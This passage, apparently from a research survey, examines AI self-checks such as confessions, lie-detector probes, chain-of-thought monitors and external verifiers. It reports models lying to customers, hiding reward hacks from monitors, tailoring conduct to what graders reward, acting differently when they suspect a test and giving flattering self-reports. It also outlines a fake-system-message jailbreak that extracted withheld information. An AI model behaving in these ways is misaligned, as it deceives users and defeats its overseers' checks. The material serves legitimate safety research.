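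A confession can also miss problems because it follows a fixed structure. Barak and colleagues caution that a model may honestly answer the questions it is given without revealing a problem that the developer never thought to ask about. A chain of thought can reveal such problems because the model writes it while working on the task, not in response to particular questions.

The help page's order to discourage returns creates this kind of difficulty, because the model can list "discourage returns" as an objective and truthfully report that it complied. The confession reveals the lie about the recall only if the model also lists answering truthfully as an objective or mentions the conflict under uncertainties. Asking specifically about false statements to customers would be safer than asking a general question, but it would cover only the faults the company had thought of.

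Even a perfect lie detector would have a similar gap. Anthropic points out in an August 2026 study of lie detection that a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false, and that a detector can only score assertions.

### Confessions alongside the chain of thought

If a model writes out its reasoning, a developer could have a monitor read that instead of asking for a confession. Barak and colleagues compared monitors that read the chain of thought, the confession or both. The monitor with the confession often did worse than the one with the chain of thought, though the confession sometimes helped. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which a confession isn't designed to report because it isn't misconduct.

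Confessions have an advantage when there is little reasoning to read. OpenAI found that they still worked when the model answered without a chain of thought. The confessing model also shares weights with the one that answered and can draw on the activations it computed while answering. This could help it report things it never wrote down, but Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether a model describes its own conduct more accurately than another model's.

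In a related test, Li and colleagues had the original GPT-4.1 do the agent tasks and the fine-tuned model answer the questions about them afterwards, using the transcript. The fine-tuned model detected hidden objectives slightly less well than when it had done the tasks itself, and revealed noticeably fewer details. It was also easier to mislead with a cover story. A developer might still prefer this arrangement, because the model that serves users then doesn't have the side effects of fine-tuning.

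Fine-tuning may not always be worthwhile. In its August 2026 study, Anthropic found that on unfamiliar kinds of lie, detectors made by fine-tuning a model did barely better than models only prompted to judge. Larger prompted models often did better than the fine-tuned ones. Another method that needs no training is reading the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it lied, described in the previous section.

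### From experiment to routine use

OpenAI described its confession training as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data. Its researchers later said they wanted to study confessions further before deploying them. They hoped to add confession requests throughout ordinary reinforcement learning, so that work on honesty would grow with work on capabilities.

Confessions could be useful in training even if they miss many of a model's faults. When a model admits that it passed a test without solving the task, the developer learns that the test is flawed and can fix it so that training stops rewarding the hack.

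Using confessions with the public would create a security problem. One participant in a contest for breaking AI safeguards described sending models a fake system message that asked for a reply in several fields, including one for the user and one for any information the model was withholding. After a few exchanges, the models usually began to reveal that information in the field for withheld information. The participant reported that this worked on more than 20 models. Barak replied that a model trained to confess would have to accept requests to confess only from genuine system messages. He added that a confession needs to report that the model withheld something and why, without including the information itself.

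A developer would also find it hard to test confessions to serious misconduct before relying on them. A fair test has to be on-policy, meaning it uses the model's own misconduct, and most of that is minor. Examples from other sources can mislead, as they do in tests of self-review, and a model organism built to misbehave seriously may confess differently from a model that came to misbehave on its own.

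## Can the checked model influence its checker?

A checked model can influence its checker, even unintentionally. Training has done the most measurable damage. When a developer rewards a model for not triggering a check, the model may stop committing the fault, or it may continue without being detected.

### Four routes

The checked model can influence its checker in four ways. The checker may read text that the model wrote. If the two share weights, both may make the same factual error. If a developer rewards the model for outputs that the checker does not flag, training pushes the model toward such outputs. The model may also deliberately conceal problems from the checker.

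Researchers have observed an effect of shared context called self-attribution bias, in which a model judges work more leniently when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Safety researchers had worried that a scheming model would knowingly approve harmful actions by its own copies. Khullar and colleagues point out that self-attribution bias can have a similar result in much weaker models that aren't scheming.

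Because the checker has the same weights as the model it checks, a fresh reviewer would pass the outdated load figure for the extension leads, and confessions tend to miss sincere mistakes. The checker doesn't intend to mislead anyone in either case.

A model can also learn to evade its checker without intending to. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, so a model that happens to word some of its lies in a way the checker misses will drift towards that wording. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) says that developers have also reported isolated cases of deliberate concealment. Nobody knows how common it is, because successful concealment goes undetected.

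### Stopping the fault or stopping the flag

Suppose the appliance maker trains its help-page model with a reward that also counts how many returns it avoids. An honest reply about the recall earns $a$, and a lie earns an extra $b$ because fewer customers send the heater back. A check catches a share $d$ of the lies, and each flag costs the model $c$. If the check never flags an honest reply, the expected rewards are

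$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{honest}}]=a,\qquad \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{lie}}]=a+b-cd$$

The model can avoid the penalty by telling the truth, which earns $a$, or by wording a lie so that the check never detects it, which makes $d$ zero and earns $a+b$. If lying brings no bonus, both earn the same reward, so training does not favor honesty. If there is a bonus, the undetected lie earns more.

A sensitive check seems to solve this, because the average lie loses reward whenever $d>b/c$. But training can change which lies the model tells, and so it can change $d$. If the model lies in a share $q$ of its replies, its expected reward is

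$$\mathbb{E}[R]=a+q\,(b-cd)$$

As long as $d$ is above $b/c$, the model gains by lying less often. It also gains by lowering $d$ whenever it lies at all. If $d$ falls below $b/c$ before the model has stopped lying, the model gains by lying more often. The incentive to lower $d$ is proportional to $q$, so a model that starts out almost entirely honest has few chances to learn what the check misses.

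### Preference training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector helps label training data. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

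They simulated cheap labellers, who prefer a lie unless something exposes it, and expensive labellers, who always recognise one. A probe trained on 5% of the examples selected the answers that the expensive labellers would review. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. In the notation above, $a=1$, $b=1$ and $c=3$, so lies should earn more on average than true answers only if the probe catches fewer than a third of them.

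Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the labels in two ways. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a reward model scores them, and training strengthens the better ones. In DPO, the model learns from the stored pairs of answers and writes none of its own during training. Three of the resulting models show the range of outcomes:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
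|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of them. The average reward would suggest a much lower threshold of one-third. At a catch rate of 70%, an average lie earns −0.1 and the simulated labellers prefer the lie in only about a quarter of pairs. But the model could write many answers, find the kinds of lie that scored well and tell those.

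With DPO, the share of lies stayed below 25% when the detector caught lies at realistic rates. The share rose gradually as the detector got worse, roughly in line with how often the labels favoured the lie. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a model that sees only one fixed pair of responses per question can learn a general preference for lies but struggles to learn which lies the detector will miss.

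GRPO's result also depended on how far training let the model move from its starting point. Developers often subtract a penalty for that movement, so the model maximises

$$J=R-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the output probabilities have changed from those of a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the share of lies fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased. At values below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At the lowest values, the answers collapsed into a template that opened with a note of caution and went on to vague phrases about initial reports. With a detector that caught about 90%, $\beta$ mattered much less.

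The detector used the original model's activations, so the trained model could evade it only by changing its wording. Most of the evasive answers scored below the threshold, but many still scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught these, but with more false alarms. A developer could see the shift in the distribution of scores, but would miss it by looking only at the number of flags.

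Cundy and Gleave conclude that such training is safest with a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, an algorithm like DPO, a strong penalty for diverging from an honest reference model, and a second monitor that isn't used for labelling. That detection rate is hard to reach. Their detector was trained and tested on the same kind of data, while the best recent probe caught a median of 40% of the lies that specially trained models told about their hidden goals.

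It is also unclear whether the safe conditions hold for frontier models. The experiments used one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models tend to give better detectors, but a stronger reward model needs fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. When Cundy and Gleave used GRPO with a reward model trained on the true rewards, the share of lies generally rose at a given catch rate. Frontier training also uses smaller and smaller values of $\beta$.

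### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features typical of hacks became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

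If those features track the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was behaving somewhat worse. A monitor that caught all the hacks mentioned in the reasoning, and only those, would have missed 11% of hacks at the start and 36% at the end.

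Google also did a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacks about equally often throughout. The penalty was therefore probably the cause, but two small runs are not enough to establish how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google gave the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Reasoning can become misleading even when no checker reads it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that adding a KL penalty, which keeps a model's text close to the original model's, led models to hack their tests while writing as if they were solving the problem. A plausible explanation is that the penalty kept the reasoning close to the honest attempt the original model would have written. The same kind of penalty favoured honest answers in Cundy and Gleave's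 experiments, but it does not always keep a model honest.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI reported a milder accident in May 2026. In some of its reinforcement learning, the language models grading replies could read the chain of thought of the model being trained. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI found the problem by building an automatic detector for such exposure and running it on past training.

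OpenAI concluded that letting graders see the models' reasoning during training was unlikely to have made that reasoning much less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined the two main arguments for this conclusion. The first is that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. The second is that a standard measure of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed about constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the exposure and found no difference on this measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

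The two runs differ in how strongly the reward depended on the reasoning. Google directly penalized shortcuts that the model discussed, while OpenAI's graders could read the reasoning but apparently made little use of it. Letting graders read the reasoning creates training pressure on it only to the extent that it changes the reward.

Redwood Research largely agreed with OpenAI's conclusion but thought the evidence could not rule out a rare but important effect. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those attempts. Since 1.5% of attempts were affected, that would be 15 attempts in a million, too few to show up in the graders' average scores. Over a very long training run, the model might still learn not to mention the goal, while the rest of its reasoning and the monitoring measure stayed the same.

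OpenAI's test of the graders was also too coarse to detect small effects. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two versions of the grader without the reasoning agreed with each other. If those two versions disagreed 3% of the time, for example, the test could miss an extra 1% caused by the reasoning.

OpenAI ran further experiments that deliberately rewarded features of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than any released model had received, and they did not change the features. Redwood Research found this convincing for the features OpenAI had tried, but not for rare admissions of bad aims, which training might suppress at a different speed. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed such admissions, and considered about 80% of the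 initial concern answered.

Even in that unlikely case, the reasoning would probably reveal a plan to do damage, because the model would need to work the plan out. But developers would learn less about the model's aims. Redwood Research also warned against focusing only on accidents of this kind. Rewarding a model's final answers can also change its reasoning, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs can inherit reasoning that leaves things out.

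Anthropic had an accident similar to those at OpenAI and Google. It exposed the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to graders in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes.

### Learning what the grader wants

Training can also teach a model a general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions. To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their grader.

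Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both sets described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise they had made to their supervisor.

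The study used several checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from one training run for OpenAI's o3. The run included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward completion | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any documents, so the documents did not make the model dishonest. But its dishonesty did depend on what it thought the grader wanted. The opposite belief almost eliminated the dishonesty, even though the model was also told that leadership preferred task completion.

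Each pair of documents gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences, so that a model could please only one of them. In early trials, the researchers had told models only that the grader liked a certain style of code. A model that adopted the style might have been trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users would like the style too.

The same pattern appeared in choices with no moral stakes. The researchers ran 14 coding tests in which the grader supposedly preferred one option, such as single rather than double quotation marks, while users, leadership or invented European laws called for another. Later checkpoints chose the grader's option more often on average, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Choices between the other parties' options changed little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training on reward hacking raised the average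 shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results come from unfinished versions of o3, and safety training may weaken the habit. Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training will reliably remove it, because a model that predicts its grader well also gets full reward during that training. The model may learn what is rewarded in the training situations without changing what it pursues.

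The habit matters for self-checks because a check can take the place of the grader. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor used after release as a grader if the model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the monitor rewards. If a model like this had learned that the check looks for false statements about recalls, it might be scrupulous about recalls on the help page and less careful about warranties. Its low flag rate would then reflect what the check covers more than how honest the model is.

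### What shared weights can offer

Sharing weights with the checked model may also help a checker by giving it access to reasoning the model didn't write down, a benefit Barak and colleagues see in confessions. A confessing model would get this access through attention, the part of the network that lets each new token use the activations of earlier ones, while an outside reader has only the text. The evidence for this benefit is still indirect.

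The usual remedy for self-attribution bias, moving the work to a fresh conversation, loses this benefit because it discards the activations from the original one. This matters little for finding a bug in a patch, because the evidence is in the patch. Asking in the original conversation makes more sense when the goal is to learn whether the model knew it was cheating. Even there, software can remove part of the benefit. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, the standard conversation formats of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 delete the reasoning that came before earlier tool calls.

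### How exposed different designs are

The four routes suggest how to compare checks before a developer has any miss rates for them.

| Design | Shared context | Shared false beliefs | Training pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe never used in training | Some, since the conversation shapes the activations | Yes | None directly |
| Confession with its own reward | High | Yes | Limited, since admitting a fault costs the answer nothing |
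| Reviewer in the same conversation | High | Yes | None, unless its verdict affects the reward |
| Checker trained jointly with the model | Depends on what it reads | Yes, if they share weights | Highest |

If a developer keeps a probe out of training, the model gets no reward for evading it. The probe can also detect differences that don't appear in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe distinguished lying denials of a hidden goal from identically worded honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Even then, a developer who trains ten models and releases the one the probe flags least will favour models that the probe happens to misread.

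A confession is rewarded separately from the answer, but the same weights produce both. If rewarding answers can change a chain of thought that nobody grades, it could change confessions too, so a developer would need to measure the honesty of confessions throughout training.

A reviewer in the same conversation is susceptible to self-attribution bias from the start, but its miss rate should stay fairly stable as long as nobody trains the model on its verdicts. Once training rewards approval, the model can earn more reward by writing work that looks right to the reviewer.

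Training a model and its checker together is the riskiest design because each can adapt to the other. If a single reward rises whenever a model's review approves its own work, the easiest way to earn it is to approve everything. A source of truth that the model can't influence prevents this. The calibration reward described earlier trains an answer and its stated confidence together, and it works because an answer key scores both. There is no such answer key for a model's hidden goals or private beliefs.

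### When a model suspects a test

A developer estimates a check's miss rate from tests, so a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test can distort the estimate without affecting the check itself. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and even a suspicious model may behave as it otherwise would. But with so few cases in which the model didn't consider the possibility, the tests can hardly show whether suspicion changes its behavior.

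Suppose a model hides its faults in half of the conversations where it doesn't suspect a test, and never where it does. If it suspected a test in 96% of test conversations, the developer would measure a concealment rate of 2%. If it suspected a test in only 20% of real conversations, the concealment rate in use would be 40%.

A larger test helps less than it seems to, because only 20 out of 500 conversations would be free of suspicion. Finding no concealment in any of the 500 appears to put the rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but finding none in those 20 is compatible with a rate of up to 14%. The developer should therefore report results separately for conversations with and without suspicion, and measure how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it is equally suspicious there, the test results are more likely to carry over.

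A model that suspects it is being tested can give the right answer for the wrong reason. In some of Højmark and colleagues' trials, models recognised the conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test, and one chose the user's preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. This is partly why the researchers changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. They suggest using the same approach to study other traits that models might hide when tested.

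Reading the chain of thought for signs of suspicion works only while models write their suspicions down. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations and found signs that the model was aware of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests, some faster than the institute had expected in May.

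## Do external verifiers catch what self-checks miss?

External verifiers catch many errors that self-checks miss, especially when they differ from the model they check or can test its answer against something more reliable than another model's opinion. But their error rates can be high, and no verifier that reads only the text can distinguish a lie from an honest statement with the same wording.

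### The argument from self-knowledge

The main argument for self-checks is that a model may have access to information about itself that no outsider can observe, which philosophers call privileged access. A model might be able to report that it was guessing, much as a person can report a headache before a doctor finds anything wrong. If models have this access, a developer who replaces a self-check with an outside verifier loses evidence.

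A model can report correctly on itself without having privileged access. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Song and colleagues count a model as introspecting only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of compute or less. This is a sensible standard for self-checks too, because a developer has little reason to prefer a self-check if an outsider can match it with the same amount of compute.

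They applied the standard to sampling temperature. Four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a sentence meant to be crazy and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance or than that of other models judging the same sentences.

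### Does a model predict itself better than another model does?

The standard test is to train two models on the same facts about one of them and compare their predictions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to answer hypothetical questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its reply to a prompt would be. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. If Llama's predictions came only from the training examples, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have done at least as well.

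On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. Extra training data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it further on hypothetical questions. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

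The advantage disappeared on a task much closer to a self-check. Llama correctly predicted whether it would be swayed by hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behavior 76.5% of the time. Models also did no better than simple guessing when predicting properties of their own long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by internally simulating its next word or so, which would not work for a whole review.

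Researchers also dispute what a model's advantage at predicting itself means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that every model is most similar to itself. According to the paper, models are better at modelling themselves because they share their own learned concepts, but this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing. If similarity is the whole explanation, a closely related model should predict a model's behaviour nearly as well as the model itself does.

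### Explanations and predictions of conduct

A model's explanations can also be tested, because a good explanation of one decision should help an observer predict the next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make and explain decisions, such as whether a described patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's decision about a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. Seeing the explanation eliminated between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors, depending on which model had written it.

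To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, which had the largest advantage, the model's own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors and the substitutes removed 31.7%, about nine-tenths as many.

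Self-explanations can also mislead, and between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid acting when the numbers were equal. But when the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the four men to save the four women.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied more varied behaviour from real conversations and found no advantage for self-knowledge. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour, using data about the model itself and, separately, data about the other model.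 The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own.

The most relevant question for self-checks on dishonesty is whether a model can predict its own misconduct. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models on nine evaluations that included lying under pressure, reward hacking and giving in to a user who disputes a right answer. It measured how often each model misbehaved in different situations, then correlated those rates with several kinds of prediction.

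| Prediction | Information given | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself | Its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model | The same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
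| Average measured behaviour of other models | None from the model itself | 0.53 |

Models therefore seem to answer from a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Their self-reports were also flattering. They estimated their own rates of harmful behaviours at 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a right answer under pressure, whatever the subject.

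These results conflict less than they appear to. Binder and colleagues found their advantage after training on short outputs, and Mayne and colleagues found a small one in explanations of decisions the model had just made. Blandfort and Pawar asked about situations the model was not in, and often about long tasks. So asking a model "would you lie to a customer?" is a poor substitute for testing it with customers' questions.

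### Knowing whether an answer is right

A model is likely to have much less private knowledge about whether its answers are correct, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in a model's accuracy across subjects is specific to that model.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which general-knowledge questions Llama would get right, without showing them its answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen did better than Llama at judging both models' answers, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects.

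Xiao and colleagues found that a small model trained on the successes and failures of eight models judged Gemma 3 27B's answers better than Gemma did. The trained judge, Qwen3-8B, had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for Gemma's own P(True) score. Gemma was at a disadvantage because it had no training for the task. The judge transferred less well to new kinds of question than to new models.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for private knowledge in models' activations instead of their written output. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe trained on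 another model's activations could do well by detecting whether that other model knew the answer.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations now did better, closing roughly 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. On mathematics they still had no advantage, and on one set of school problems the outside probes often did better. The factual advantage first appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. This pattern would fit a signal of whether the model has retrieved a particular fact from memory.

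The model's own probes have a real but small advantage over outside probes. In the results that include a 32-billion-parameter model, the published differences imply that outside probes scored around chance on the disputed factual questions, and the model's own probes usually scored only two or three hundredths higher. A developer also has to run a second model to find the disputed questions. Comparing the two models' answers then shows where they disagree, and that disagreement is already a good reason to involve a person.

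### Checking one's own work, a relative's or a stranger's

A checker has more to work with when it verifies a finished solution than when it predicts success. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of which models should verify solutions. They tested 37 models from seven families on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku and competition mathematics to common sense and science. The main analysis compared 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved the problems and also judged solutions, reasoning in writing before it answered "correct" or "incorrect".

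They measured how much a verifier would help if software kept asking for new solutions until the verifier accepted one. In the long run, the share of accepted solutions that are right equals the verifier's precision. Verifier gain is that precision minus the solver's original accuracy. For a solver with accuracy $a$ and a verifier with miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$, it works out as

$$\text{gain}=\frac{a(1-f)}{a(1-f)+(1-a)m}-a$$

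An accepted wrong answer is a miss, although papers on verification usually call it a false positive.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time. A lenient verifier that accepts half the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones gives correct verdicts 77% of the time and has a gain of 14 points. A stricter one that accepts 20% of the wrong answers and rejects 30% of the right ones gives correct verdicts only 74% of the time, but its gain is 24 points. The stricter verifier needs more attempts because it rejects more right answers. Lu and colleagues tested gain as a measure on 144 solver-verifier pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem, and found that it predicted the actual improvements well.

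Models gained least from verifying their own solutions, slightly more from verifying solutions by other models in their family, and most from verifying solutions by other families. Models that solved more problems were usually more accurate verifiers overall. But they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

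The gains may differ partly because the models checked different solvers' work. A strong model's own solutions contain few errors, while the average over other families includes weak solvers. By the formula, a verifier with a 20% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate produces a gain of about 8 points for a solver that is right 90% of the time and 32 points for one that is right half the time. The miss rates are better evidence of leniency than the gains, though a strong solver's remaining errors are probably harder to spot. A developer should therefore compare candidate verifiers on the same solver's answers.

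### Why similar verifiers accept more wrong answers

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar, both within and between model families. For pairs from different families, the gain fell as similarity rose.

A likely reason is that a model often checks a solution by working through the problem again. Suppose the verifier accepts an answer only when its own attempt agrees. A model that makes a certain mistake in 80% of its runs will then approve that mistake about 80% of the time when it checks itself, while a different model that makes it in 10% of its runs will approve it only about 10% of the time. Even a verifier that doesn't redo the problem may be more likely to accept reasoning that resembles its own.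 Lu and colleagues found a correlation but did not establish its cause.

The same arithmetic shows why a different model isn't always a better reviewer. A reviewer that often fails on problems the solver gets right will reject good answers, and if it can also edit them, it may make them wrong. This may be why review by a different model did harm in one of Xiang and colleagues' tests.

Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from verifying themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving, so a second round finds little more. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. This evidence is indirect, because a model can write "wait" without finding an error. Kang and colleagues found that reflection seldom changes a reasoning model's first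 answer, so the earlier checking may not have removed the errors.

Post-training seems to widen the gap between self-checks and external checks. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after post-training and found that the post-trained versions solved more problems but accepted more of their own wrong answers. Their gain from self-verification fell, while their gain from verifying other model families' answers rose.

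As with self-review, the benefit of verification depended on the kind of problem. It helped most with mathematics, Sudoku and logical formulas. It helped less with factual questions, because checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. On the help page, a second model could recalculate the heater's running cost, but it could not work out the new load figure for the extension leads.

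### Five kinds of external verifier

Verifiers can be ranked by how little they share with the checked model. The ones that share least usually settle the narrowest questions.

| Verifier, least independent first | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same family | Slips that its relatives do not repeat | Errors from shared training data and methods |
| A model from a different family | Errors peculiar to one family | Errors common to most models, and facts none of them has |
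| Retrieval from sources | Whether a chosen source supports a claim | Whether the source is right, current and correctly read |
| A test suite | Whether a program passes the tested cases | Every untested case, and whether the tests are right |
| A proof checker | Whether a proof establishes a formal statement | Whether the statement expresses what people meant |

Unlike the verifiers discussed so far, retrieval can add facts the models never learned. A search of the current manual would correct the old load figure, while a second model trained before the change might confirm it. However, a language model usually has to find the right passage and decide whether it supports the claim, and it can fail at either step. The source may also be too short to settle every detail, as with the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles that Manakul and colleagues used.

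Running a test suite gives an observed result instead of an opinion. But if the model being checked misread the task and also wrote the tests, its program and tests may share the same misunderstanding.

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee. Persuasive writing does not help a proof pass Lean, so the hundred-conjecture study could count solutions without relying on anyone's judgement of the arguments. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement. Suppose the appliance maker proves that the heater's control program never lets the temperature exceed 60°C. If the statement refers to the sensor's reading, the proof is still valid even if a faulty sensor lets the heater overheat.

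A slip in translation can also make a formal statement empty. If a theorem applies to all whole numbers greater than five and less than three, there are no such numbers and the proof is trivial. According to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five sets of formal problems and reported 4,833 findings, including empty statements, unprovable ones and loopholes in the surrounding software. They confirmed 398 of these mechanically. Another system automatically translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

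### How often external verifiers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifiers that score models' answers during reinforcement learning. The error rates below come from different tests, so they are more reliable for identifying the kinds of mistakes verifiers make than for ranking the verifiers.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker with an answer key, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% |
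| Language-model verifier, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, deliberately altered answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak language-model judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak language-model judge, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Cai and colleagues tested a language-model verifier and a rule-based checker on the same set of competition problems. The formula for verifier gain implies that their language-model verifier would raise the accuracy of a solver that is right 60% of the time to at most 79%. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, but it needs an answer key, which a developer doesn't have for customers' new questions.

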